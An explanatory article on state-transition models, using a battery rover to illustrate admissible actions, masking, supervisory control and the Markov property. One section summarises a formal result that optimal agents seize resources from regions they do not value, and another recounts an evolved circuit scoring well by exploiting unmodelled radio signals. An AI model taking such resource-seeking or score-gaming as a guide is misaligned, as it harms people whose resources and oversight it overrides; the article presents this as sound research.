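# Modelling an agent's possibilities with states, admissible actions and transitions

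## States, actions and transitions, with a twelve-state example

A state-transition model describes a system by the states it can be in, the actions open to an agent in each state, and a rule for which states may follow. Control engineers use such models to steer machines, and computer scientists use them to prove that programs behave correctly. The models are also used in artificial intelligence (AI), where a planning program searches a model for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what makes something an agent. People in all these fields use the models to answer similar questions, such as what an agent will do if it follows a given rule, what it could bring about if it acted differently, and whether there is anything it can prevent for ever.

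The answers are calculated from facts that the modeller put in by hand. The calculated answers are easy to confuse with those facts, so it helps to take the parts of the description one at a time.

A *state* is a description of the system at one moment. It should contain everything about the past that matters for what can happen next. *Reasoning about Action and Change*, a survey of the field by Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), uses the example of a computer with three states: on, stand-by and off.

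An *action* is a label for something the agent can select at a given moment, such as "shut down". Its effect depends on the state, and two different labels may have the same effect. An action is *admissible* in a state if the model allows it there, and A(s) is the set of actions admissible in state s. In the survey's example, "shut down" is admissible only while the computer is on.

A *transition* is one step of the system, written as a triple of state, action and next state, such as (on, shut down, off). The *transition relation* is the set of all triples that the model allows. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, define it this way and interpret the last member of the triple as a state that could result if the agent carries out the action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions in which each begins in the state where the previous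 one ended. For example, "on, shut down, on, shut down, off" is the trajectory of a computer that failed to shut down at the first attempt.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on the current state or the history so far. It restricts the trajectories that the model allows from a given start to those that an agent following the policy could produce.

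### Three forms of transition

In the simplest models, every admissible action has exactly one next state. The transition relation is then a *transition function*, f(s, a) = s′, and anyone who knows the starting state and the sequence of actions can work out every later state. This form suits the question "What will happen if the agent does this?" Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, builds admissibility into the function, which has a value for a state and an action exactly when the action is applicable in that state.

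Often a modeller can name the possible outcomes of an action without knowing which of them will occur. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues cover this case by letting "shut down" lead from "on" to the set {on, off}. With sets of successors, the modeller can ask both what might happen and what must happen. To predict the next state, the modeller takes every state the system might be in now and collects the possible successors of each under the chosen action. The union of those sets contains every state the system might be in next.

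If the modeller also knows how likely each outcome is, the model can have a *transition kernel*, which gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′. In the survey's example shutting down succeeds with probability 0.9 and leaves the computer on with probability 0.1. One can now ask how likely an outcome is. Starting from a probability b(s) for each present state, the probability of finding the system in s′ one step later is

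b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · p(s′ | s, a),

that is, the chance of being in s times the chance of going from s to s′, added up over all s. States, actions and a transition kernel together make a *controlled Markov process*. Adding a reward, a number that scores each step, turns it into a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.

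A kernel contains more information than the other forms. Removing the probabilities and keeping only the next states whose probability is above zero gives a set of successors for each action. If every set has exactly one member, the model is a transition function.

Some questions can be answered without transition probabilities. Take the policy "shut down whenever the computer is on". With the kernel, the chance that the computer is still on after n attempts is 0.1ⁿ, which is one in a thousand after three attempts and shrinks towards zero. With only sets of possible successors, the trajectory in which every attempt fails for ever remains possible, and the model cannot mark it as improbable. Planning researchers rule this trajectory out by assuming *fairness*, which means that if the same action follows the same state infinitely often, each of its possible outcomes must also occur infinitely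 often. Hofmann and Geffner (2024) state in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* that the policies that reach the goal of an MDP with probability 1 are exactly those that solve the underlying problem with sets and fairness. So the computer will eventually be off whether the success rate is 0.9 or 0.09, but the average number of attempts is about 1.1 at the first rate and about 11 at the second.

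The choice between the forms depends on the modeller's knowledge as well as on the system. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of turning off a computer. For someone who knows little about computers, the action has an uncertain result, because the machine sometimes stays on. An expert can tell in which cases it will stay on, and can therefore treat the same action as deterministic, with an effect that depends on the state. To do this, the expert splits "on" into finer states, such as "on and responding" and "on and frozen". The choice also depends on convenience. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deterministic State-Transition Systems* that deterministic models can be attractive because they are fairly easy to build and use, even though most real environments violate some of their assumptions.

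### Where the description came from

Several fields arrived at this description within about twenty years, each with its own problem in view.

The mathematician Richard Bellman wanted a general theory of decisions made in stages, such as running a production line or restocking a store. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, describes a system by a set of state variables and treats choosing a decision as choosing a transformation of those variables. He first defines a policy as any sequence of decisions. Comparing all possible sequences soon becomes impractical, but Bellman argues that a rule for choosing the present decision from the present state is enough. The paper also distinguishes deterministic processes, in which the state and decision determine the outcome, from stochastic ones, in which they determine only a distribution of outcomes. A stochastic process has no single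 final result to maximise, so one has to compare policies by their average results.

In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) applied the scheme to a machine that wears out. The machine has k possible sources of failure, and its state records, for each source, how many items the machine has produced since someone last examined that source. The decisions are to carry on producing, to inspect and perhaps replace a part, or to replace it outright. With finitely many states, numbered 1 to M, the effect of a decision q is described by a transition kernel, which is a table of the probabilities aᵢⱼ(q) of passing from state i to state j.

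Control engineers also had to change their methods before they came to model systems with states. Raginsky, in *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*, recounts how engineers of the 1930s and 1940s described a system from the outside, by a transfer function that relates its inputs to its outputs. This method worked poorly for systems that change their behaviour over time or have several inputs and outputs. An instability inside the system also might not show up in the transfer function, and feedback from the output could not then correct it.

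Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, took the state as basic instead. The model is Newtonian mechanics, where the present positions and momenta of the particles, together with future forces, fix all later motion, however the particles got there. The state is the least one needs to know about the past to predict its effect on the future. Kalman's axioms provide for a set of states, a class of "admissible inputs" and a "transition function", and they impose a consistency condition. Running the system from time t₀ to t₂ must give the same final state as stopping at t₁, noting the state and starting again from there with the same inputs. The paper also shows that, for linear systems, input and output relations determine only the part of a system that inputs can influence and that affects the outputs, so two systems with the same input and output relations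 can differ internally.

The idea entered AI through logic. John McCarthy wanted a program, the Advice Taker, that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts. McCarthy (1963), in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, calls the complete state of affairs at an instant a *situation* and compares it to a point in the phase space of physics. A situation includes everything that is the case, whereas Kalman's state in control theory includes only what is needed. Nobody can write down a complete state of affairs, so the theory uses partial facts about a situation, such as that it is raining. From seven such statements about a room with a box and some hanging bananas, McCarthy derives that a monkey in the room can get the bananas. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, replaced this formalism with one built around the expression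 result(p, σ, s), which stands for the situation that results when person p carries out σ starting from situation s. It works as a transition function, except that σ may be a whole strategy as well as a single action.

Computer scientists needed this description for programs in which several processes run at once. The state of such a program includes its control state, which is the point each process has reached in its instructions, and its data state, which is the values of its variables. *Formal Verification of Parallel Programs* (Keller, 1976) models a program as a set of states with labelled steps between them, without distinguishing control from data. This model is now called a labelled transition system. Keller used it for proofs by induction. If a property holds at the start and every transition preserves it, it holds in every state the program can reach. One property proved this way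 is mutual exclusion, which means that two processes never use the same resource at the same time.

### The rover

The rover is a small battery-powered vehicle that works near a charging dock. Its position is 0 (at the dock), 1 or 2, and its charge is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each state is a pair (position, charge), so there are 3 × 4 = 12 states. For example, (1,2) means that the rover is at position 1 with two units of charge.

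The rules are these:

- At the dock the rover may wait, which is free, or charge, which fills the battery to 3. With at least one unit of charge it may also move out to position 1.
- At position 1, if it has charge, it may move in to the dock, move out to position 2, or wait.
- At position 2, if it has charge, it may move in to position 1 or wait.
- Every move costs one unit of charge, and so does every wait away from the dock.
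- With no charge away from the dock, the rover is stranded for good.

The rover always knows its own position and charge, and nothing else acts on it. It takes one action per time step. Each admissible action in a state leads to exactly one next state, so the rover has a transition function, which a table can list in full. A dash means the action is not admissible in that state.

| State | wait | charge | out | in |
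|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,3) | – | – |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,3) | (1,0) | – |
| (0,2) | (0,2) | (0,3) | (1,1) | – |
| (0,3) | (0,3) | (0,3) | (1,2) | – |
| (1,0) | – | – | – | – |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | – | (2,0) | (0,0) |
| (1,2) | (1,1) | – | (2,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,3) | (1,2) | – | (2,2) | (0,2) |
| (2,0) | – | – | – | – |
| (2,1) | (2,0) | – | – | (1,0) |
| (2,2) | (2,1) | – | – | (1,1) |
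| (2,3) | (2,2) | – | – | (1,2) |

In each row, the actions without a dash make up A(s) for that state. Of the table's 48 state-action cells, 26 have an entry, so the transition relation has 26 triples. In (0,3), "wait" and "charge" have the same effect because the battery is already full.

The rows for (1,0) and (2,0) are empty, so a trajectory that reaches either state ends there. Hunter and Delgrande fill such gaps with loops, so that an action without a listed effect leaves the state unchanged. The rover needs only one loop at each of these two states, and only when a calculation requires trajectories that never end. A stranded rover then repeats its state at every later step.

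Start the rover at the dock with a full battery, in (0,3), and send it out. The row for (0,3) gives (1,2). Let it wait there for one step, perhaps to take a measurement, and it is in (1,1). Moving in brings it to (0,0), at the dock with an empty battery, where it can still charge:

(0,3) → out → (1,2) → wait → (1,1) → in → (0,0) → charge → (0,3)

The rover is back where it started and can make the same trip as often as it likes.

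Now send it out twice in a row. The first step is the same as before and leads to (1,2). The second leads to (2,1), two moves from the dock with charge for one. Turning back at once gets it only as far as position 1:

(0,3) → out → (1,2) → out → (2,1) → in → (1,0)

Waiting at position 2 would have been no better, since it leads to (2,0). The battery ran out on the third step, but the rover could no longer get home after the second "out". The two trajectories are identical up to (1,2), where the rover could still have gone home.

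A small change to the rules makes the other forms of transition relevant again. Suppose there is loose sand at position 1, and the wheels sometimes spin when the rover tries to move in, using a unit of charge without moving it. One rover starts in (1,1) and another in (1,2), and both follow the policy of moving in until they reach the dock. Under the original table, both get home. With sets of successors, "in" leads from (1,1) to {(0,0), (1,0)} and from (1,2) to {(0,1), (1,1)}, so either rover may get home or end up stranded, and the sets give no reason to prefer one position to the other.

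Adding probabilities to the transitions shows how much a spare unit of charge reduces the rover's risk of being stranded. The standard rover never slips, but suppose that on sand its wheels grip with probability 0.9 on each attempt. From (1,1), the rover has one attempt, so it reaches the dock with probability 0.9 and is stranded with probability 0.1. From (1,2), it reaches the dock on the first attempt with probability 0.9 and moves to (1,1) with probability 0.1. It then has one more attempt, so it reaches the dock on the second attempt with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and is stranded with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The spare unit of charge therefore cuts the risk from one in ten to one in a hundred. A fairness assumption doesn't help here, because it rules out only endless runs of slips, and the battery runs out after at most two attempts.

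Tables like this one grow quickly. If the rover could also carry a rock sample, each of the twelve states would split in two, one with the sample and one without, making 24. Ten such yes-or-no facts would make 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 states. Bolander makes the same point with a father who has to fetch n parcels from the post office. Each parcel is either there or at home, so there are at least 2ⁿ states, although the length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to n. Planning researchers therefore write rules that give a condition and an effect for each action, as in the list above, instead of writing out the table. For most of the problems they study, computing the whole table is infeasible, and a good planning program explores only the parts relevant to the goal.

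## Which actions are admissible, and what happens when the list is wrong

The dashes in the rover's table make (1,0) a dead end and prevent the rover from recharging in the field. A modeller can record these restrictions in several ways, and the choice can change the answers.

### Ways of writing down A(s)

Planning researchers write a condition for each action, called its *precondition*, and A(s) is the set of actions whose preconditions hold in s. For example, the precondition of "out" is that the position is below 2 and the battery has at least one unit of charge. Control engineers often work with numerical actions, such as a voltage or a steering angle, so they write a constraint set. If the rover had a throttle u that could draw no more than the battery held, the constraint would be 0 ≤ u ≤ charge, and A(s) would be an interval instead of a short list.

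Much software, though, requires every action to have a result in every state. A learning program usually picks from the same fixed list of action labels in every state, so the modeller has to replace each dash with a result. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, mention penalties, blocked transitions and actions that do nothing. The modeller can also add a *sink*, a state that the system never leaves, and send every forbidden action there. The results for the rover are as follows.

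| What replaces a dash | Triples | "charge" at (2,1) | The stranded rover at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 26 | not admissible | has no next state |
| no effect | 48 | stays at (2,1) for free | stays at (1,0) for ever |
| a sink | 52 | goes to the sink | goes to the sink, whatever it picks |
| no effect, with a penalty | 48 | stays at (2,1) and pays | stays at (1,0) and pays at every step |

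Letting forbidden actions have no effect breaks the rule that every wait away from the dock uses a unit of charge. A rover at (2,1) can now pick "charge", which does nothing, and stay there for ever with one unit left in the battery. In the original table, it has to use that unit on its next step. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that an invalid action is strictly worse than some valid one, however the environment handles it. That is plausible for trying to open a door that isn't there, but it is false for the rover if staying at position 2 with charge in the battery has any value.

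A penalty fixes this only if it is large enough. Suppose the rover earns 1 for every step that ends at position 2 with charge remaining. Under the original table, a rover that starts from (0,3) can earn this only once, on arrival. With a penalty of 0.5, it can go to (2,1) and pick "charge" forever, gaining a net 0.5 per step. The penalty must be at least 1 to remove this gain.

If a sink stands for a crash, a rover at (1,0) crashes on its next step, because every label leads to the sink. But if forbidden actions have no effect, the same rover never crashes. Whether a stranded rover can avoid a crash forever therefore depends on how the modeller replaced the dashes. The safest practice is to keep a record of the original dashes and ignore the added triples when working out what the rover can do.

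Even the original table overcounts the options at (0,3), where "wait" and "charge" have the same effect, so the three actions lead to only two next states. If forbidden actions have no effect, "in" becomes a third label for staying put. A rover that picked labels at random would stay with probability 2/3 under the original table and 3/4 with the extra label, although nothing about the rover has changed. Any numerical measure of options therefore has to compare outcomes and ignore names. The table still needs both "wait" and "charge", because they lead to different states at (0,2).

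Some lists also exclude actions the agent should not take, along with those it cannot take. Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if its preconditions hold and it is safe, so walking into lava is invalid even where nothing prevents it. By the same reasoning, a designer might delete "out" at (1,2) because a rover that takes it can no longer get home. The resulting table would also fit a rover whose motor jams in that state, so a reader couldn't tell whether the action was impossible or just unwise.

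### How the encoding affects learning

The choice of encoding also affects what a learning program learns. Many such programs score each action and turn the scores into probabilities. Training raises the scores of actions that led to good results and lowers the others. One way to handle forbidden actions is *masking*, which sets their probabilities to zero before the program chooses. The alternative is to let the program try them and get worse results.

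Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found that masking continued to work well as the number of invalid actions grew. Programs that received a negative reward for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first positive reward. Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation. Their example is a corridor with a staircase at the end, where "descend" is the only action that reaches the goal. Everywhere else in the corridor "descend" is useless, so training lowers its score. The same parameters produce the scores in every state, so the score at the staircase falls too, before the program has ever been there. For n actions, they prove that after T training steps the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most

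e^(−K) / n,

where K adds up the suppression from each step. With ten actions and K = 5, that is less than one in a thousand. The proof assumes that the scores are linear in some shared description of the state, and that "descend" has been worse than a valid action at every visited state. Experiments with deep networks in the game environments Craftax and MiniHack showed the same suppression.

Masking requires a correct mask at every step, which the program may not have after training. Huang and Ontañón report that their program still behaved usefully with the mask removed, whereas Zabounidis and colleagues say that training with masks and deploying without them fails. The environments differ, and the second group's had many actions that are rarely valid. To address this failure, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid. It scored 43.2 with predicted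 masks and 43.9 with the true ones.

### Events that a controller can and cannot prevent

The rover's A(s) contains things the rover can make happen. In a factory or a communication network, much of what can happen next is not up to the controller. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) therefore begins with a system, the *plant*, that produces events by itself. In the paper, a machine can be idle, working or down. An idle machine may start, a working machine may finish or break down, and a broken machine may return to service.

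In supervisory control theory, events are either *controllable*, meaning that a supervisor can disable them, or *uncontrollable*, such as a breakdown or the loss of a packet in a network. The supervisor observes the events so far and decides which controllable events to permit next, but it cannot choose which of the permitted events occurs. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (2026) still uses this division and defines a valid control decision as one that leaves every uncontrollable event enabled.

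The division determines which behaviour a supervisor can impose. Let L be the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, and let K be the non-empty set of sequences that a designer wants to permit, including the beginning of every permitted sequence. Some supervisor can hold the plant to exactly K if and only if, for every sequence w in K and every uncontrollable event u,

if wu is in L, then wu is in K.

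No uncontrollable event may take the plant out of the permitted set. The specification "The machine may run but never breaks down" fails this test because a breakdown can follow any start. A specification that fails always has a largest part that passes, and that part gives the least restrictive supervisor. In this example, that supervisor never lets the machine start.

Ramadge and Wonham's larger example has a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each animal has its own doors, and the supervisor can close all of them except one cat door, which joins rooms 1 and 3. The two animals must never share a room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, the supervisor cannot stop the cat from joining the mouse, so it has to act earlier to prevent this arrangement. In the solution, the supervisor shuts the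 mouse in once the cat leaves its starting room. Once the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse use only the rooms from which it can get back.

Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, point out that many real controllers do more than prevent events, so they add *forcible* events, which a supervisor can trigger before any other event occurs. Forcing and preventing are separate powers. For example, an air traffic controller can force a plane to land within 15 minutes but cannot prevent it from ever landing.

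In the rover example, this extra power determines whether the rover can safely leave the dock. Suppose another program drives the rover, and a supervisor has to make sure that it never gets stranded. The supervisor can block moves but cannot block "wait", because time passes anyway. It must then keep the rover at the dock permanently, since even a rover that leaves with a full battery might wait twice at position 1 and run out. If the supervisor can also force "in", it can let the rover go out from (0,3) or (0,2), block a second "out", and force the rover home from (1,1). The 26 triples are the same in both cases, so a transition table does not specify which actions anyone can block or force. Most planning models simply assume that the agent can bring about any admissible action at will.

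### Resources that unlock actions

An agent's options often depend on its resources. The rover's charge is part of its state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, treat resources separately and let them determine which actions are admissible. They wanted to examine Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources, since resources help with almost any goal.

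The universe in their model has n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ and a transition function Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ), so its next state depends only on its current state and the action taken there. At each step the agent holds a set of resources and may allocate some to each region. If it allocates Rᵢ to region i, it can choose any action in the set Aᵢ(Rᵢ) there. One action, HALT, needs no resources, so an action is always available. Another function determines which resources the agent gets back from each region, and unallocated resources carry over to the next step.

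The resources need not be physical. For example, a technology can be a resource that lets the agent turn raw material into something else. The model can also represent space travel, if actions in a distant region have no effect until the agent has used the resources needed to get there.

A *strategy* is a finite sequence of actions and allocations. It is *feasible* if the agent has the resources it allocates at each step and those resources unlock the actions it takes. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores and follows a feasible strategy with the highest total.

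The results depend on a few definitions:

- A *null action* returns nothing beyond the resources that went into it.
- An action *preserves resources* if it returns at least what went in.
- A *cheap lunch* in a region is a feasible series of actions there, given certain resources, in which every action preserves resources and at least one is not null. It is a *free lunch* if it needs no resources.
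- A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle or has already allocated to that region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to build and return that energy later. But the formal definition requires every single action to preserve resources, so solar panels qualify only if the model treats construction and the energy return as one step.

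The lemma concerns a region i to which the agent is *indifferent*, meaning that it gives every state of that region the same score. If a feasible strategy has only null actions in region i, then replacing those actions with a compatible cheap lunch gives another feasible strategy with the same total score. The old actions in region i produced nothing that the other regions could have used, and the lunch borrows only what those regions were not using and returns it at every step. By induction over the steps, the agent always has at least the resources it had before, so it can repeat all its old actions in the other regions. Those regions therefore end in the same states as before. Region i may end in a different state, but this doesn't change the score because the agent is indifferent to that region.

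If the old strategy was optimal, then so is the new one. So when a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with an optimal strategy, some optimal strategy takes a non-null action there (the first theorem). A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if one exists in region i, the same conclusion holds whatever the agent wants in other regions.

So far, leaving region i alone might be just as good. A second theorem gives a condition under which it is worse. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. If the resources from a compatible cheap lunch make possible a strategy that scores more than u in those regions, then every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. A third theorem covers an agent that does care about region i. If its scores for that region differ by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds when the strategy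 scores more than u + Δ in the other regions.

In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one unit. The agent's score is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over the regions. Suppose the agent's own region is 00, with weight 1, and a neighbouring region is 10, with weight 0. If the agent leaves the neighbour alone, it can score 1 by burning one of its own bits to flip the other. If it burns both of the neighbour's bits, it can flip both of its own and score 2. Every optimal strategy therefore burns the neighbour's bits. Giving the neighbouring region a positive weight w does not always protect it. That region then adds between 0 and 2w to the score, so the third theorem guarantees interference whenever 2 > 1 + 2w, or w < 1/2.

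The proofs are short because the model already contains most of the conclusion. Extra resources can never hurt the agent, since it can leave them idle without penalty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also list several limits. Real physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. The agent stands outside the world it acts on, so nothing in a region can damage or improve it without a special rule. Modelling its death, for instance, requires a rule that removes every action with an effect once certain regions enter certain states. They call such rules ad hoc. The agent also always finds the best strategy, which no real program could do.

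Applying the theorems to the Earth requires the further premise that a cheap lunch exists here. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, and about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in the biomass on an average square metre. These figures show that the energy is there, but not that a given system can collect it without a net loss of resources, against whatever resistance it meets. The argument is strongest for a system much more powerful than humanity. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a plain-language summary of the paper, objected that nobody can prove a hypothesis about the world with a toy model. It also matters how far the result survives changes to the model and how relevant the model is, and the commenter expected it to hold up well on both counts.

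### Lists that change between visits

In the rover's table, A(s) is the same on every visit to s. But in an online advertising system, the adverts available for the same user and query can differ from one day to the next, perhaps because a campaign has run out of money. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies MDPs in which chance determines the available actions at each visit.

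Their example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or go to the second, and either choice earns 1/2. In the second, "down" earns nothing, while "up" earns 1 but is available only with probability p. Both actions lead back to the first state. A planner that assumes every action is always available will always go to the second state and take "up" when it can. It averages (1/2 + p)/2 per step, whereas staying in the first state earns 1/2. If p is 0.1, the planner gets 0.3 per step instead of 0.5.

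One solution is to make the set of available actions part of the state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP but can add many states. The rover has four labels and so 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, which could turn its twelve states into as many as 192. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this by observing that the value of taking an available action does not depend on what else was available. An optimal policy can therefore be a ranking of the actions for each state, and the agent takes the highest-ranked action available.

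This assumes that the set of available actions is drawn at random at each visit to a state, independently of earlier events. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) gives failing robot actuators as an example of varying action sets, but a broken actuator usually stays broken, and then the state has to record the breakage. Other work relaxes the assumption of a fixed list differently. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019), the number of actions changes over the agent's lifetime, and the policy's form does not depend on that number. In *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the set differs from one episode to the next, and the agent observes it before acting.

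### Actions the agent has not found

An agent may also have actions that it does not know about. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the example of someone playing a video game without having read the instructions. In the paper's model, the agent is aware of only some of the actions it could perform in a state, and it can choose only from those. It also has an *explore* action, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. The agent would have no reason to explore unless it suspected that there were actions it did not know about.

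The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that the t-th attempt to explore a state reveals a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier attempts failed. It may rise with t, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and has fewer places left to try. It may also fall, as when a mathematician looks for a proof and begins to doubt that there is one.

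Imagine a rover at the dock that doesn't know it can charge. Exploring is free, so it can try as often as it likes. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1), the probability that the first t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), which is 1% after 99 attempts. If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², which is the example in the paper, the probability is

(t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

After 99 attempts, the probability that the rover has not learned to charge is still 50.5%. That probability never falls below one half, so the rover has at best an even chance of learning to charge, however long it searches.

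In general, whether an agent can learn to perform near-optimally depends on the sum D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … . The chance that every attempt fails is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t), which is at most e raised to minus the sum. If the sum is infinite, this chance shrinks to zero, and Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to perform almost as well as an agent that knew all its actions from the start. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, some chance of failure always remains, and no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance, even if the agent knows how many actions it is missing and how much reward they would bring. The learning time is polynomial if the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, but exponential if it grows like the logarithm of the logarithm.

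The algorithm explores each state a set number of times, then stops the agent from exploring there again by giving exploration a reward of minus infinity. This penalty prohibits the action outright, unlike the rover's penalty of 0.5. But the algorithm needs D as an input to set the number of attempts, and that is a lot to know about actions nobody has thought of yet. The requirement is reasonable for a helicopter whose finite set of control settings can be tested at random, because each test then has the same chance of success and the sum of these chances is infinite. For a search through possible proofs, it is hard to see how to obtain D.

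### Effects missing from the designer's model

Halpern and colleagues assume that a complete list exists and that only the agent lacks part of it, but the designer's model can also be incomplete. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output alternates at a steady frequency. An evolutionary algorithm searched for switch settings on a board whose programmable switches could connect ten transistors in any combination. It tested each circuit on the real board and scored the measured output against a target of 25 kHz. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

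Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target, but some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input resistance that a receiver needs.

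The algorithm never went beyond its list of actions, because it could only set switches and the board's designer had provided every setting. The state and the transitions were incomplete, because nobody had included the radio waves in the room or the possibility that an open switch and some printed tracks could act as a receiver. An explore action that reveals new labels would not have helped, because no label was missing.

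Other circuits also depended on their surroundings in unexpected ways. Some stopped working when the experimenters unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because it had been their path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of new kinds of sensor, because the programmer has to specify beforehand which features of the environment can affect the device. Their simulation of the successful oscillators included all the stray capacitance they expected to find, but it failed to oscillate. When they represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, the simulated circuit worked. A model can therefore include such an effect once somebody has discovered it, but it is hard to know beforehand what to include.

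## What the state must contain

Bird and Layzell's first simulation of their oscillators failed because its state left out the oscilloscope. The *Markov property* is an exact test of whether a state includes enough:

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀).

The state must contain enough information that anyone who knows the present state and action can predict the next state as well as someone who also knows everything that happened before. In a model without probabilities, the present state alone must determine which actions are admissible and which states may follow each of them.

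Whether the property holds depends on how a system is described, so it can hold for a rover under one choice of states but not under another.

### A state that records only position

Suppose the rover's state is just its position. A rover that leaves the dock with a full battery can wait once at position 1 and still get home, but a second wait strands it. The state is "1" before and after each wait. Whether waiting strands the rover depends on how long it has been away, which the state does not include.

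No transition table for the three positions correctly describes what the rover can do. If "in" always works at position 1, the rover can wait there a hundred times and then drive home. If "in" is never admissible there, the rover can never come back. A modeller could let "in" lead to the set {0, 1}, which covers both cases, but then a stranded rover might still recover on a later attempt.

Adding probabilities doesn't help either. Suppose engineers log many trips on which the rover waits at position 1, once on half the trips and twice on the other half, and then tries "in" once. In the log, "in" works half the time. A kernel with that probability predicts that a stranded rover would get home within five more attempts with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, when the true probability is zero. If the rover had always turned back at once, the logged success rate of "in" would have been 100%.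 The estimated kernel therefore depends on the policy the rover followed, so it is a poor guide to what the rover could do under a different one.

### Adding variables

The simplest repair is to add the missing variable, the charge, which brings back the twelve states. Other variables might also work. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that many representations can make the same environment Markov. For example, the number of steps the rover has been away works as well as the charge, but only if the rover always leaves the dock with a full battery, because then the charge is 3 minus that number.

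The missing variable is often a rate or a running total. The state of Kalman's particles, for example, must include momenta as well as positions. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, describes classical physics as approximately "2nd-order Markov", meaning that the last two positions are enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) proves that, in a setting where past costs matter, the current state and the accumulated cost together suffice for computing an optimal policy. The accumulated cost is a real number, so adding it to the state can make a finite set of states infinite.

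There is a test for missing variables. Let φ be the function that turns each history h, the record of everything the agent has observed and done, into a state. The states have the Markov property if

P(s′ | h, a) = p(s′ | φ(h), a)

for every history h and action a. In other words, all histories that end in the same state must give the same chances for what comes next. A single pair of histories with different chances proves that something is missing. Proving that nothing is missing is much harder, since it takes knowledge of how the system works and not just a log of what it has done so far.

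### The whole history as the state

The complete history always works as a state, because the equation holds trivially when φ leaves every history unchanged. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that no simpler summary is sufficient when one assumes nothing about the environment.

The drawback is that no history ever repeats, as Hutter points out, because every step makes it longer. A learning program therefore can't estimate a transition probability by counting what happened on earlier visits to the same state, since there were none. The rover's round trip also no longer returns it to its starting state, because (0,3) with one trip in the record is a different state from (0,3) with an empty record.

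The number of possible histories also grows quickly with their length. A rover that stays at the dock with a full battery for ten steps, picking "wait" or "charge" each time, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories, and all of them leave it in (0,3). *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns that expanding the states to histories of length H could have complexity of order (|S| + |A|)^H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With the rover's twelve states and four actions, this is over a million for H = 5.

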